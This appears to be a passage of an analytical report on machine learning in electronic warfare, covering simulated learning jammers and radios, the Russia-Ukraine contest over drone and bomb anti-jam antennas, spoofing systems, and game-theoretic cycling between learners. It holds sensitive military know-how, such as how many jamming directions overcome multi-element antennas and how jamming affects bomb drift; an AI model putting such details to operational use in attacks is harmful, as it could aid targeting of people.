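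Grekhov and colleagues argue that conventional hopping is vulnerable to a jammer of this kind even when the sequence is truly random, but their own result makes that hard to accept. Their radio learned roughly uniform random hopping, which ordinary hopping with a good secret key achieves without any training. A jammer on one of 16 channels will still hit a randomly hopping radio by chance about once in 16 slots. The researchers therefore added error-correcting codes, which send extra bits that let the receiver repair damage. Codes that could repair only one or two errors significantly reduced message loss.

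A better reason for a radio to learn is that channels differ in quality. A radio that hops evenly spends much of its time on poor channels, but it becomes predictable if it favours the good ones. Chen and Zhou (2026), in *Model-Adaptive and Risk-Constrained Frequency Hopping Against Predictive Jammers*, measured this trade-off in a simulation with 12 channels and a jammer that attacks one channel per slot. The jammer would hit an evenly hopping radio in 8.3 per cent of slots. Their baseline, an existing bandit method that favours channels with good results, delivered 3.24 megabits a second but was hit in 17.2 per cent of slots.

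Chen and Zhou then added the expected risk of a hit to the radio's scoring, which reduced hits to 13.4 per cent with almost no loss of data. A stricter version also capped the risk in every slot. This brought hits down to 10.8 per cent but lowered the data rate by about 4 per cent. When they tightened the cap until hits fell from 12.4 to 8.5 per cent, close to the level of even hopping, the radio lost about 17 per cent of its data rate.

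These results generously assume that, before choosing a channel, the radio is given the probability that the jammer will attack each one. In practice it would have to estimate those probabilities. Chen and Zhou prove that if no estimate is wrong by more than a given amount, the risk of a hit cannot exceed the cap by more than that amount. The proof also requires that the jammer commit to its attack before the radio transmits, so it does not cover a jammer fast enough to detect the transmission and follow it.

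### Why a jammer rarely knows whether it succeeded

The jammer in the four-channel example always got feedback on whether its jamming had worked. A real jammer has to infer this by observing its target from outside, whereas a radio can check which messages reached its receiver and a radar can examine its own echoes.

Suppose the jammer correctly judges whether an attempt succeeded only 70 per cent of the time. On the favourite channel, it recognises 70 per cent of its hits and mistakes 30 per cent of its misses for hits, so it records success in 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 46 per cent of attempts. On any other channel, it records success in 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 38 per cent. It therefore sees a gap of 8 percentage points instead of the true 20. The formula now gives 7.84 × 0.484 ÷ 0.0064, or about 593 observations per channel, 7.5 times as many as before. The search takes 24 seconds instead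 of 3, and the regret from an even search grows from 47 hits to about 356. At 50 per cent accuracy the gap disappears, and the jammer cannot identify the favourite channel however long it searches.

*Co-Evolving Zero-Day Jamming* (Aissou, Chou and Kim, 2026) simulates a jammer that has to rely on indirect signs. It picks up the acknowledgements that a receiver sends when a message arrives intact. A missing acknowledgement is ambiguous, because a message can also fail when the signal fades naturally. The jammer must also infer whether the defenders have detected it, since they change channel when they do. It treats the disappearance of their signal as a sign of detection, but this sign arrives one frame (100 time slots) late. The jammer's reward is the share of messages that failed, minus a penalty whenever it infers that the defenders have detected it.

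Even with these handicaps, the simulated jammer made the link fail more than 80 per cent of the time in most of the signal conditions that Aissou and colleagues tried. They report that it was 33 per cent more effective than an earlier bandit-based jammer. However, in their model the jammer could hear a channel perfectly while transmitting on it, and could overhear every acknowledgement on a separate channel. A military radio that hides its acknowledgements, or sends none, would remove one of the two clues.

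Results from real transmissions are less favourable to the jammer. *Cooperative Mitigation against Learning-Based Reactive Jammers* (Hazra and Harshan, 2026) tested a defence in which the target moves to a partner's channel. The two then share power so that the total energy on each channel looks almost the same as before, which should keep the jammer attacking a channel that no longer carries the message. The test used three software-controlled radios indoors, less than a metre apart. One stood in for the jammer's receiver and recorded the signals on the partner's channel. Four machine-learning classifiers then tried to tell from the recordings whether the target had moved. They were right about 56 to 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

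Training the classifiers on examples of the defence improved the results only slightly. But the classifiers used only the signal's energy, which the defence holds steady, so a jammer that measured something else might do better. Detecting evasion is also different from judging whether a particular transmission got through. As a rough illustration, if the four-channel jammer judged whether its jamming had worked with 58 per cent accuracy, it would need about 3,800 observations per channel, and the search would take two and a half minutes.

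### Learning the opponent's rule

A radar can learn faster because its echoes show what the jammer did. Liu, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning an Opponent-aware Anti-jamming Strategy via Online Convex Optimization*, simulated a radar with this advantage. In each round, the radar picks one of 81 frequency combinations and a jammer responds immediately. The radar keeps a probability of choosing each combination. After each round, it lowers the probabilities of combinations that would have performed badly, then rescales all the probabilities so they add up to 1.

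This is a form of online convex optimization: "online" because the radar updates as the contest goes on, and "convex" because the cost it tries to reduce has no false low points in which a learner could get stuck. The difficulty is limited feedback. An ordinary bandit method learns only the cost of the combination that the radar used. Liu and colleagues tried two ways of extracting more from each round:

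- **Modelling the action.** The radar identifies the jammer's move from the echo and calculates how all 81 combinations would have fared against it. In theory, this removes a factor of √81, or 9, from the guaranteed limit on regret.
- **Modelling the opponent.** The radar also counts how the jammer has responded to each recent sequence of moves, predicts its next response and prepares for that.

They tested both against three simulated jammers. The first chose its moves at random with fixed probabilities. The second followed a strict rule based on the radar's last two pulses, and the third attacked the frequencies that had been most common in those pulses, with some randomness. They compared the methods with Exp3, a standard bandit method, and a deep Q-network, a general-purpose form of reinforcement learning that uses a neural network to estimate the long-term value of each choice. The table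 shows roughly how many rounds each method needed before it consistently reached a target signal quality.

| Jammer | Exp3 | Deep Q-network | Action model | Opponent model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed odds | 9,000 | 40,000 | 1,500 | 8 |
| Strict rule based on recent pulses | No figure | 200,000 | No figure | 1,200 |
| Partly random rule based on recent pulses | No figure | 1.2 million | No figure | 2,200 |

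Where the table gives no figure, the method did not reach the target. If a round took a millisecond, the opponent model would need between one and just over two seconds against the two jammers that react to recent pulses. The deep Q-network would need more than three minutes against one of them and 20 minutes against the other. By this measure, which learning method a system uses can matter as much as whether it learns at all.

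The comparison also favors the opponent model because all three simulated jammers followed an unchanging rule based on recent moves, as the model assumes. The deep Q-network had no such assumption built in and had to learn the pattern. The theoretical guarantee weakens as the jammer's memory grows, because the limit on regret rises with the square root of the number of possible histories. If the rule can depend on both sides' last two moves, and each side has 81 options, there are more than 43 million possible histories.

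Some reported speed gains have nothing to do with learning from an opponent. *A Fast Anti-Jamming Cognitive Radar Deployment Algorithm Based on Reinforcement Learning* (Cai, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network that chose positions for radars about 7,000 times faster than evolutionary search methods, with similar coverage. The network was trained in advance, in simulation, and the jammers' positions were known and fixed, so its speed is little evidence of how quickly a radar could adapt to a jammer that changes its behaviour.

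### Opponents that change

A bandit's past results are useful only while the opponent keeps behaving the same way. The four-channel jammer with 70 per cent accuracy needs 24 seconds to find the channel the radio uses most. If the radio changes that channel every 20 seconds, the jammer will always be working from outdated results.

*How to Combat Reactive and Dynamic Jamming Attacks with Reinforcement Learning* (Sagduyu, Erpek et al., 2025) attributes part of the problem to how researchers train these systems. Many studies use a jammer that ignores what the radio does, so the radio learns to maximise its immediate reward because its choices don't affect what happens next. A policy trained this way fails against a jammer that reacts, because a high-power transmission may succeed now but attract jamming in the next slot.

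Their answer is Q-learning, a type of reinforcement learning that includes later consequences in each score. After every step, the radio updates the score for the action it took:

new score = old score + *α* × (reward + *γ* × best score available next − old score)

The learning rate *α* sets how far one result can move the score, and *γ* sets how much future rewards count. Sagduyu and colleagues used 0.1 and 0.95. With those values, if an action has a score of 2, earns a reward of 3 and leads to a situation whose best score is 4, the total in brackets is 3 + 0.95 × 4 − 2 = 4.8. The score rises by 0.1 × 4.8 = 0.48, to 2.48. An action that brings a high reward now but leads to jamming gains less, because the best score available next is lower.

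In their simulation, the jammer listens for transmissions and attacks when it detects one. It also adjusts its sensitivity according to whether it attacked in the previous slot. The radio learned to transmit just faintly enough to escape detection. When the researchers changed how strongly the jammer received the radio's signal, jamming rose sharply, then fell as the radio relearned. With one channel, the radio's total reward was about three times that of a radio fixed at full power (37,054 against 12,060). With two channels, it was about twice that of a radio that switched between them at regular intervals (43,737 against 22,195).

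A learning radio can therefore recover from a change if it has time. The training ran for four million steps, and the single-channel conditions changed only once every million steps, which takes nearly three hours at 100 steps a second. The radio relearned in a small fraction of that time, but the simulation does not show how it would cope with an opponent that changed tactics every few seconds. The jammer reacted by fixed rules and did not learn.

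### Hidden signals and deceived classifiers

A system that learns by trial and reward can start without recordings of the enemy, but a recognition network needs them. If engineers train the network on peacetime signals, it may mislabel a signal reserved for wartime as a familiar one. Researchers have therefore built networks that can also flag a signal as new.

The detector that Aissou and colleagues built to oppose their learning jammer works this way. They trained it on normal traffic and three known kinds of jamming. It represents each kind as a cluster of similar examples, and when a new frame falls outside every cluster, it can start another. To avoid acting on a chance fluctuation, it first makes two slightly altered copies of the frame and checks that both give the same result. It detected between 86 and 92 per cent of the learning jammer's attacks, compared with 68 to 76 per cent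 for an earlier method. But the unfamiliar attacks came from three separately trained versions of one jammer design, a narrow sample of what an enemy might invent. A system that detects a new signal also still has to find a response by trial and reward.

An enemy can also try to deceive the classifier. In simulations, Xing, Dai and colleagues (*Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity*, 2026) found that attackers could make radar classifiers mislabel signals without access to the classifiers' inner workings. One defence is to avoid relying on the label alone. The radar that Wang and colleagues designed also takes measurements from a separate passive receiver, which listens without transmitting, before it chooses a response. They included the receiver to improve the radar's decisions in general, not specifically to defeat deception, but an attacker would have to mislead both the classifier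 and the receiver consistently.

The result of each response is another check, since a response based on a false label will usually earn a poor reward. This check protects a radio or radar better than it protects a jammer, because a radio can count the messages that arrive, while a jammer's target can go silent to pretend the jamming worked.

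## How fast Russia and Ukraine adapt to each other's jamming

Russian and Ukrainian forces usually need weeks or months to adapt to each other's jamming, while simulated radios and jammers can find a new tactic in seconds or minutes. People do most of the adapting that public sources describe. The war is the best available test of the claim that machine learning makes adaptation fast, because both sides have strong reasons to hurry and the wreckage of their weapons shows some of what they changed.

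### Two weeks to three months

Samuel Bendett, a drone analyst at the American research organisation CNA, surveyed both sides' technology in the summer of 2025. He concluded that they were developing new drones, and new defences against drones, on a cycle of two weeks to three months. The war correspondent David Kirichenko said the cycle usually took a few months but sometimes only a few weeks, for instance when Russian crews experimented with new frequencies or frequency hopping. The journalist David Axe reports both estimates in an article for CEPA, a Washington think tank.

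These are the judgements of close observers, and they cover much more than jamming. In Axe's main example, Russian vehicles began advancing under fog in October 2025, when most Ukrainian drones still carried daylight cameras, and the advantage faded in December as thermal cameras spread. Axe describes the cycle as a few weeks long, but he also says it is 12 times faster than an American cycle of three or four years, which would make it three or four months. The short end of Bendett's range probably applies when a crew can retune a radio, and the long end when new equipment is needed.

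In *From Shahed to Geran*, a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Kateryna Bondar and Nicole Errera examine the Geran, Russia's version of the Iranian Shahed attack drone. They conclude that feedback from combat changes production within weeks. Their clearest physical evidence is a Geran that Ukrainian forces shot down on 15 October 2025, one week after its satellite receiver was fitted. This shows how quickly a drone can get from the factory to the front, but not how long engineers needed to design the receiver. The history of the drone's antennas is a better guide to design time.

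### The antenna contest

The first Gerans flew a programmed route by satellite navigation, with motion sensors as a back-up. Ukraine responded by jamming and spoofing the satellite signals. Russia's main defence has been the controlled reception pattern antenna, or CRPA, which combines several small antennas, called elements, to filter out signals from chosen directions.

A simple example is an antenna with two elements half a wavelength apart, which is about 9.5 centimetres for the main civilian GPS signal. If a jammer is level with the drone and in line with the elements, its signal reaches the second element half a cycle after the first. The peaks from one element then line up with the troughs from the other, so they cancel when the receiver adds them. A signal from a satellite directly overhead reaches both elements at once, so adding the outputs makes it stronger. If the jammer moves,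 a processor adjusts the timing and strength of each element's output to cancel the signal from the new direction.

Each extra element lets the processor cancel interference from one more direction, so an antenna with *n* elements can resist up to *n* − 1 separate sources. A software update can't raise that limit, which is three for a four-element antenna. The processor adjusts to interference in a fraction of a second, but it normally follows a fixed mathematical rule and carries over no information from one flight that would help on the next.

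The dates below come from Bondar and Errera's reconstruction of the Geran.

| Seen on the Geran | Antenna | Elements | Sources it can resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Iranian Nasir | 4 | 3 |
| Mid-2023 | Russian Kometa-M4 | 4 | 3 |
| January 2025 | Chinese, in a circle | 8 | 7 |
| March 2025 | Chinese, in two rings | 16 | 15 |
| June 2025 | Chinese, in a square grid | 16 | 15 |
| Mid-2025 | Russian Kometa-M8 and M12 | 8 and 12 | 7 and 11 |
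| End of 2025 | Russian Kometa-M16 | 16 | 15 |

Four-element antennas were standard for more than two years, and then new designs appeared every two to six months. The dates are approximate. United24 Media, for example, dates the discovery of a 16-element Chinese antenna on a Shahed to January 2025, two months earlier than the table does. In September 2026, the Ukrainian defence adviser Serhii Beskrestnov expected 20-element antennas to appear that month, according to *Russia is working to modernize its weapons on every front* (Mukhina, 2026).

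Bondar and Errera interpret the rising number of antenna elements as a series of Russian responses to better Ukrainian jamming. This is plausible, but they date only the Russian changes, not the Ukrainian jammers. The table therefore shows how often Russia changed its antennas, but not how long it took to respond to any particular threat.

Some of the changes also failed. By March 2024, Russian weapons other than Geran drones carried an eight-element antenna, the Kometa-R8, apparently made of two four-element units side by side. Ukraine's monthly interception rate against Gerans rose from 77 per cent in February 2024 to 97 per cent in May. An apparent Russian technical report attributed the rise to a flaw in the antenna and recommended arranging the eight elements in a single circle. It is unclear whether Gerans ever carried the R8, and interception rates also depend on guns and missiles,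 so the report may overstate the antenna's role. The circular design was in use by January 2025, eight months after the interception rate peaked.

Intelligence officials and experts cited in Livingstone (2026), *Russia is giving its drones bigger antennas to beat Ukrainian jamming*, estimate that by November 2026 Ukraine needed roughly twice as many jammers to stop each upgraded Shahed. This matches the geometry, since overwhelming a 16-element antenna takes interference from 16 directions, twice as many as for an eight-element antenna and four times as many as for the original four-element one. The estimate may therefore reflect the number of elements more than results in combat.

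Jammers are not used up like missiles, so stopping a hundred drones does not take a hundred times as many jammers as stopping one. But enough jammers must reach the same drone at the same time, from directions far enough apart that its antenna treats their signals as separate. That is feasible around a capital city but much harder along a front of more than a thousand kilometres. Before Livingstone's report, air force spokesman Yurii Ihnat had said that suppressing one Shahed took more stations than before, according to Ukrinform's *Russia upgrades Shahed drones with new tech, EW protection*.

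### The queue at the antenna factory

A new design helps only when a factory can make enough of it. Russia's Kometa antennas come from the VNIIR-Progress plant in Cheboksary, which also supplies them for Iskander-M and Kalibr missiles and guided bombs. In the spring of 2025 the plant had a waiting list of three to five months and could not meet demand even for the bombs, according to an assessment quoted in *Russia Putting Anti-Jam Antennas on Foam Decoys for Shaheds* (2026). A wait that long could exceed Bendett's whole cycle.

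Ukraine responded in part by attacking the factory. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine confirms strike on Russian drone and missile component plant in Cheboksary* (2025) reports that Ukrainian forces hit the plant on the night of 25 November 2025 and started a fire. They struck it again in May 2026, first with Flamingo cruise missiles and then with long-range drones, according to UNN.

The first attack did not cause a lasting shortage of antennas. In May 2026, Beskrestnov told RBC-Ukraine that 12-element antennas had begun appearing on Gerberas, cheap drones that Russia uses largely as decoys. The first Gerberas had no protection against jamming, so the upgrade suggests that the plant was by then making more antennas than Russia's strike weapons needed.

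Russia could turn to Chinese antennas if it lost the VNIIR-Progress plant, but a sudden switch could significantly delay production of long-range weapons, according to an assessment cited in The Public's *‘Flamingo’ strike on VNIIR-Progress*. The Kometa also depends on foreign suppliers. In October 2026, Ukrainian intelligence listed 37 foreign electronic components in it, 28 of them American.

### Measuring the effect on guided bombs

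Russia also fits these antennas to its guided bombs, known as KABs. Most are old Soviet bombs with added wings and a satellite navigation kit. When jamming blocks the satellite signals, the kit relies on motion sensors, and their errors push the bomb further off course the longer it glides. If a sensor misreads acceleration by 0.01 metres per second squared, the drift grows with the square of the time, reaching 18 metres after one minute and 200 metres after 200 seconds. A 250-kilogram bomb that lands 30 to 40 metres from a dugout will concuss the people inside but may leave the shelter standing. Jamming therefore protects people best if it begins early in the bomb's glide.

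Crater positions give a rough measure of whether the jamming still works. In *У 2026 році російські КАБи суттєво збільшили точність ударів*, a study for the Ukrainian outlet Texty.org.ua, Drozdova (2026) used satellite images to compare two heavily bombed parts of the front, one near Selydove in 2025 and the other near Huliaipole in 2026. Ukrainian troops shelter mainly in the treelines between fields, so accurate bombs should hit treelines more often than they would by chance.

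An image from 11 June 2025 showed 704 craters near Selydove, where fields covered about 69 per cent of the area. If the bombs had fallen at random, about 218 would have landed outside the fields, in treelines or settlements, but 285 did, 1.3 times as many. In the Huliaipole area between May and July 2026, this ratio ranged from almost 2 to about 3.5, depending on the date of the image.

Drozdova's team does not know where the Russians were aiming, as Militarnyi's *Researchers* (2026) points out, which weakens the comparison. The team also had to compare two different places because the front had moved, and the ratio depends on the landscape. Near Selydove, 31 per cent of the land was not field, so the ratio could not have exceeded 3.2 even if every bomb had landed outside the fields. A ratio of 3.5 is possible only where fields cover more of the ground.

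The estimated improvement in accuracy depends on how much of the Huliaipole area was not field. Suppose that some bombs hit the treeline or settlement they were aimed at and the rest fall at random. The accurate share near Selydove in 2025 would then be about 14 per cent. If a fifth of the Huliaipole area was not field, the accurate share there in 2026 would be between 25 and 63 per cent, depending on the date. If only a tenth was not field, it would be between 11 and 28 per cent, and the worst date in 2026 would be no better than 2025. Together, the figures suggest that accuracy improved, but "3.5 times" does not mean that the bombs became nearly three times as accurate.

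Drozdova attributes the improvement, which became noticeable in late 2025 and early 2026, to new antennas. Limited production could explain the timing. Observers first found eight-element antennas on the bombs in March 2024 and 12-element ones in April 2025, yet bombing near Selydove was still poor in June 2025, when the Kometa plant had its waiting list. By these dates, at least half a year passed between the first sighting of the 12-element antenna and a visible change on the ground.

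Russia now fits its guided bombs with 16-element antennas, sometimes two per bomb. Texty.org.ua (2026), in *Why Russian guided bombs are becoming more accurate*, treats the pair as one 32-element system that can be jammed only from at least 32 directions at once. That holds if one processor combines all 32 elements. If each antenna works separately, as the two halves of the Kometa-R8 apparently did, 16 directions might be enough, though even that would be hard to arrange over a trench line. 24 Канал's *Російські КАБи стали значно точнішими* (2026) reports the study's conclusion that Ukraine cannot place so many jammers along the whole front and is fielding them more slowly than Russia is fielding antennas.

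Accuracy fell slightly between May and July 2026, which the researchers suggest may be a sign that Ukrainian jammers were adapting. The drop could also be due to a change in targets, because by then the bombers had destroyed almost every treeline in the area and were moving west.

### What Lima has achieved

Ukraine's best-known countermeasure is Lima, the spoofing system that guards Kyiv. *The Silent Electronic Battleground Shaping the Future of Warfare* (MacDonald and Nikolaienko, 2026), a *Wall Street Journal* report, describes two Russian ballistic missiles that were heading for a government site in Kyiv but crashed into the Dnipro River. Night Watch, the unit that operates Lima, says the system's signal brought them down. Around the same time, navigation apps on many phones in the city placed their users in Peru. These false locations are good evidence that Lima was transmitting, but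 they don't establish why the missiles missed.

Night Watch says it brought down a Kinzhal, a Russian hypersonic missile, in November 2025. VnExpress' *'Cuộc chiến vô hình' tại Ukraine thay đổi tư duy quân sự* (2026) reports the unit's explanation that a false position made the missile turn so sharply at high speed that it broke apart. An officer in the unit says Lima works across a radius of almost 200 kilometres. Its operators admit that it sometimes disrupts Ukrainian drones, which limits how freely they can use it.

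If these accounts are right, better antennas have not made spoofing useless. This may be because a basic CRPA cancels the strongest signals it receives. A jamming signal has to be strong, but a false satellite signal can be almost as faint as a real one, so the antenna may not cancel it.

Other success rates come from people with a stake in them. A commander in Ukraine's drone forces told reporters that electronic warfare defeats 70 to 95 per cent of radio-controlled drones in his area. The manufacturer Phantom Defense says its systems detected more than 11,500 Russian drones in a year and neutralised about 7,500, or 65 per cent. An air force official claimed in early 2026 that jamming neutralised nearly half of the Gerans in some night attacks. These figures describe different weapons in different places, so they cannot be combined into a trend. They suggest that jamming still stops many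 drones, though not all, after four years of countermeasures.

### Where AI is in use

AI could help with three jobs in this contest: finding and sorting signals, choosing frequencies or jamming responses, and guiding a weapon after its link is lost. MacDonald and Nikolaienko write that both sides constantly change frequencies to jam and avoid each other, and are "increasingly using AI to do that". Their claim mainly concerns the choice of frequencies, but it could refer to a radio that picks its own channel in flight or to software that helps an engineer plan the next day's frequencies. Only the radio would resemble cognitive electronic warfare.

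More detailed accounts describe people identifying signals and finding countermeasures. The Ukrainian officer known as "Secret" expects his soldiers to identify unfamiliar signals themselves, test countermeasures and share what works with other units, according to Laichter and Moroziuk. After one of his units set up its equipment, Russian drones began flying around the position, an adaptation that requires only that someone notice the losses and draw a new route.

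Several systems that look intelligent follow fixed rules. Since the summer of 2025, Russia's Geran drones have carried Chinese modems that form a mesh network, in which every drone relays signals for its neighbours. If one link fails, the network automatically reroutes signals, as an ordinary computer network does. Colonel Pavlenko, who heads electronic warfare for the Ukrainian armed forces, told Janes that Russia launches a mass attack with mesh-linked weapons at least once a week, but he distinguished these attacks from a true drone swarm.

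AI guidance after the loss of a link is much better documented. Valle (2026), in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, reports that people still fly the drones by hand, while neural networks recognise objects and steer the last stretch to the target. According to CSIS, some Gerans carry a camera with built-in computer vision, although most of the cameras its study lists are simpler and some are ordinary security cameras. The clearest use of AI in this electronic war is therefore to reduce the effect of jamming in a weapon's final seconds. These accounts identify no jammer or radio that learns from its opponent during a mission, and the work of engineers, soldiers and factories is enough to explain a cycle of adaptation that takes weeks or months.

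### Does jamming push weapons towards autonomy?

Jamming can lead a side to make its weapons more autonomous, even if no jammer uses AI. A small jammer beside a target may stop a drone that needs its pilot until impact, but it achieves little against one that software steers for the last 500 metres. A side whose drones keep failing near their targets therefore has a reason to install that software.

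Without a working link, a pilot cannot call off a drone's attack. With one, the pilot can turn the drone away at the last moment after seeing a civilian or receiving an order to stop. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone that relies on software guidance without a link for the last 500 metres cannot be called off for the final 18 seconds, while one that loses contact 20 kilometres out and finds its own target cannot be called off for 12 minutes. The second case would be far more serious in a crisis, because a government that had decided to stop an attack could not do so.

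The Geran's history complicates this argument, because the weapon became easier to control from the ground over the same years in which Ukrainian jamming intensified. Early models flew to fixed coordinates without AI, and nobody could recall them after launch because they had no communications link. Russia then added an improvised mobile-phone modem in November 2023, standard telemetry in early 2025 and mesh radio from the summer of 2025. By early 2026, an operator in Russia could watch video from a Geran and redirect it in flight.

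Fibre-optic drones are an even stronger counterexample, because they send commands and video through a thin glass cable that unreels as they fly, leaving no radio signal to jam. Euromaidan Press' *How Russia built a jam-proof drone force* traces the turning point to spring 2025, when Russia's Rubicon unit used them to destroy or damage hundreds of Ukrainian vehicles in the Kursk region within weeks. The analyst known as Tatarigami says that 60 per cent of Russia's small piloted drones in some key sectors later used fibre. The pilot keeps control until impact, so in this case jamming has made weapons harder to stop without making them autonomous.

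Drones cannot trail a fibre-optic cable for hundreds of kilometres, and the supply of fibre depends heavily on China. Chinese shipments of optical fibre to Russia grew from 119,000 miles in May 2025 to 328,000 miles in August, when China sent Ukraine 72 miles. Mesh radio covers longer distances, but only when enough drones are in the air to relay the signal, and it also depends on China for modems.

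A satellite link works only as long as the satellites' owner allows it. In February 2026, the American company SpaceX disabled thousands of Starlink terminals that Russian forces had obtained illicitly, some of which they used to control Geran drones. This sped up Russia's move to mesh radio, another kind of link, although Russia could have relied on onboard software alone.

The push towards autonomy is therefore strongest where fibre cannot reach, the radio network is too sparse, and the target moves, making fixed coordinates useless. Long-range attacks on ships or mobile missile launchers fit these conditions better than most of the fighting along the Ukrainian front. Where an army can keep an operator connected, it has good military reasons to do so, because the operator can choose a better target and report what happened. Valle similarly argues that full autonomy may be technically possible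 but is hardly desirable militarily.

### What software can and cannot speed up

How much time AI could save depends on which step is slow. Suppose, as an invented example, that countering a new antenna takes 90 days: 10 to study a recovered wreck, 20 to design a response and 60 to build and distribute the equipment. If software did the study and design instantly, the response would still take 60 days. But if the response is only a new frequency that every jammer in the field can already transmit on, nothing has to be built, and the same software could cut the response time from 30 days to minutes. Cases close to both have occurred in the war.

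Secret's crews trapped drones, or tricked them into disconnecting from their operators, by watching how the drones reacted and experimenting with the equipment they already had. A learning system might find such tricks sooner, and the other side could often counter them by reprogramming the drone. Machine learning could plausibly shorten this part of the contest from weeks to minutes, if the system can detect which of its attempts worked.

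Adaptation in the antenna contest, by contrast, depends on hardware as well as software. Even if a Ukrainian program instantly recognised a 16-element antenna, Ukrainian forces would still need transmitters in 16 places to jam it. Russian engineers could design a successor overnight but still wait months for the factory to make enough of them. Fibre-optic cable replaces the radio link, which leaves a learning jammer nothing to attack. Faster software might increase demand for hardware, because a side that keeps losing the contest over frequencies has more reason to buy cable or a better antenna.

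Two forces that entered a crisis with thousands of programmable radios and jammers already in place could change frequencies and techniques many times before either needed newly manufactured hardware. The manufacturing limits that slow Russia and Ukraine over months would therefore do little to slow either side in the first hours of a crisis.

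## When two learning systems face each other

Even if jammers and radios come to adapt in seconds, the escalation argument also depends on a second claim, that two such systems reacting to each other will behave in ways nobody foresaw. Since about 1950, mathematicians have studied players who learn from each other. Their results support part of this claim, because two learners can keep adjusting to each other indefinitely without settling down. But those adjustments need not grow more intense, as escalation requires.

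### A game with two channels

Suppose a radio has two channels, and a jammer can attack only one at a time. In each time slot, both choose a channel simultaneously. If they choose the same one, the jammer blocks the message; otherwise, the message gets through. This is a zero-sum game, because one side's gain is the other's loss.

As in the earlier four-channel example, the jammer can exploit any preference the radio shows, so the radio does best to choose at random with equal odds, which limits the jammer to a 50 per cent success rate. The jammer also does best with equal odds, because the radio can exploit any channel that the jammer attacks less often. When both play 50/50, neither can do better by changing its own odds, so the pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium. It is the only one in the game, because at any other odds at least one side has a reason to change.

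A simple machine might react to its opponent's last move instead of choosing at random. The jammer would then attack the channel the radio just used, and the radio would avoid the channel the jammer just attacked.

| Slot | Radio | Jammer | Message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | Gets through |
| 2 | A | A | Blocked |
| 3 | B | A | Gets through |
| 4 | B | B | Blocked |
| 5 | A | B | Gets through |

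Slot 5 is the same as slot 1, so the pattern repeats forever. Each side uses each channel half the time and the jammer blocks half the messages, as at the equilibrium. Unlike at the equilibrium, the sequence is predictable, so a jammer that detected the four-slot pattern could block every message.

### Averages settle, but behaviour may not

A better learner uses the whole history of the game. In a 1949 RAND report, George Brown suggested a procedure in which each player chooses the best reply to everything the opponent has done so far. Robinson's *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game* (1951) proved that in a two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of choices, this procedure leads to the value of the game, the average result that each side can guarantee. In the two-channel game, the value is 50 per cent of messages blocked.

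For jamming, her proof uses two running figures. The first is the most the jammer could have blocked by staying on one channel against the radio's past choices. The second is the least the radio could have lost by staying on one channel against the jammer's past choices. The game's value always lies between them, and the gap shrinks towards zero as play continues.

That result describes averages, and the slot-by-slot play can look very different. Suppose the jammer attacks whichever channel the radio has used more, the radio uses whichever channel the jammer has attacked less, and each stays put when the counts are equal. If they begin as in the table, the radio spends 3 slots on A, then 10 on B, 18 on A and 26 on B. After about 2,500 slots, the overall share of blocked messages is within about one percentage point of 50%, but the jammer is blocking nearly 100 messages in a row and then missing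 the next 100. Although the average looks like an even contest, the operator's link alternates between working perfectly and failing completely, for longer each time.

Brown's players switch abruptly from one channel to the other, but many machine-learning methods shift their odds gradually and keep some randomness. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) studied a large family of these methods and proved that two such learners generally do not settle either. Each learner favours the choices that would have worked best so far but is penalised for relying too heavily on one of them. In the two-channel game, the radio drifts towards A and the jammer follows, then the radio drifts towards B and the jammer follows again. Their odds circle the 50/50 point without reaching it, and from almost any start they repeatedly return arbitrarily close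 to where they began.

The proof combines two facts. First, when measured in the players' accumulated scores, a group of nearby starting points keeps the same volume as the game proceeds, so it cannot shrink to a single point. Second, a quantity that combines both players' scores stays constant, like the energy of a frictionless pendulum, and this stops the players from spiralling inward. The result holds even if the two sides use different methods from the family, and it extends to networks of competitors. Learners of this kind can settle only if the game has a single equilibrium in which every player sticks to one fixed choice, and the two-channel game has no such equilibrium.

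The theorem describes players who adjust continuously and know what each option would have earned. A jammer that has to guess whether its last attack worked has much less information. Jamming is also not perfectly zero-sum, since transmitting uses energy and can reveal the jammer's location. The theorem shows that endless chasing can result from normal learning, without any malfunction, but because of these differences it cannot predict what two particular military systems would do.

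It also matters how the learners behave if they never settle down. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) treats cycles as a middle case between settling down and chaos, because they keep moving but remain regular enough to interpret. Engineers might not know which channel two systems will use at a given moment, but still know that the pair will cycle within certain limits. This weakens the claim that a duel is unpredictable. It weakens the claim less for a battle with dozens of jammers, radios and radars, because stable cycles in games with many players are still poorly understood. A laboratory that measures performance only by regret cannot tell whether systems settle, cycle or behave chaotically, because, as Mertikopoulos and colleagues point out, all three can have equally low regret.

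### Simulations in which both sides learn

In most of the simulations described earlier, one side learned while the other followed fixed rules, but there are a few exceptions. *Static and dynamic jamming games over wireless channels with mobile strategic players* (2023) had a receiver and a jammer learn at the same time by Q-learning, and both settled on stable strategies in a small proof of concept. *Anti-Jamming Games in Multi-Band Wireless Ad Hoc Networks* (2021) found by mathematical analysis that an "arms race" between a network's hopping policy and a jammer ended in an equilibrium after a few rounds. In that equilibrium, the jammer sweeps through the channels in a fixed order. The analysis also finds an equilibrium under some conditions for jammers that behave less predictably.

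These results are compatible with the cycling theorem, which covers only one family of learning methods, in games where the players' interests are directly opposed. With other learning methods or other rewards, players can settle into stable strategies. Whether two real systems would cycle or settle therefore depends on design details that each side keeps secret.

Zhang, Wu and Hu (2025), in *Fast Adaptive Anti-Jamming Channel Access via Deep Q Learning*, simulated a more even contest between a radio and two jammers, one with a fixed pattern and one that learned by deep reinforcement learning. The learning jammer gained a point whenever it overheard that a message had failed and lost one whenever a message arrived. The radio learned from the quality of its signal and was also trained to predict roughly how much energy each channel would carry next. This additional task cut the training it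 needed by up to 70 per cent compared with standard deep reinforcement learning.

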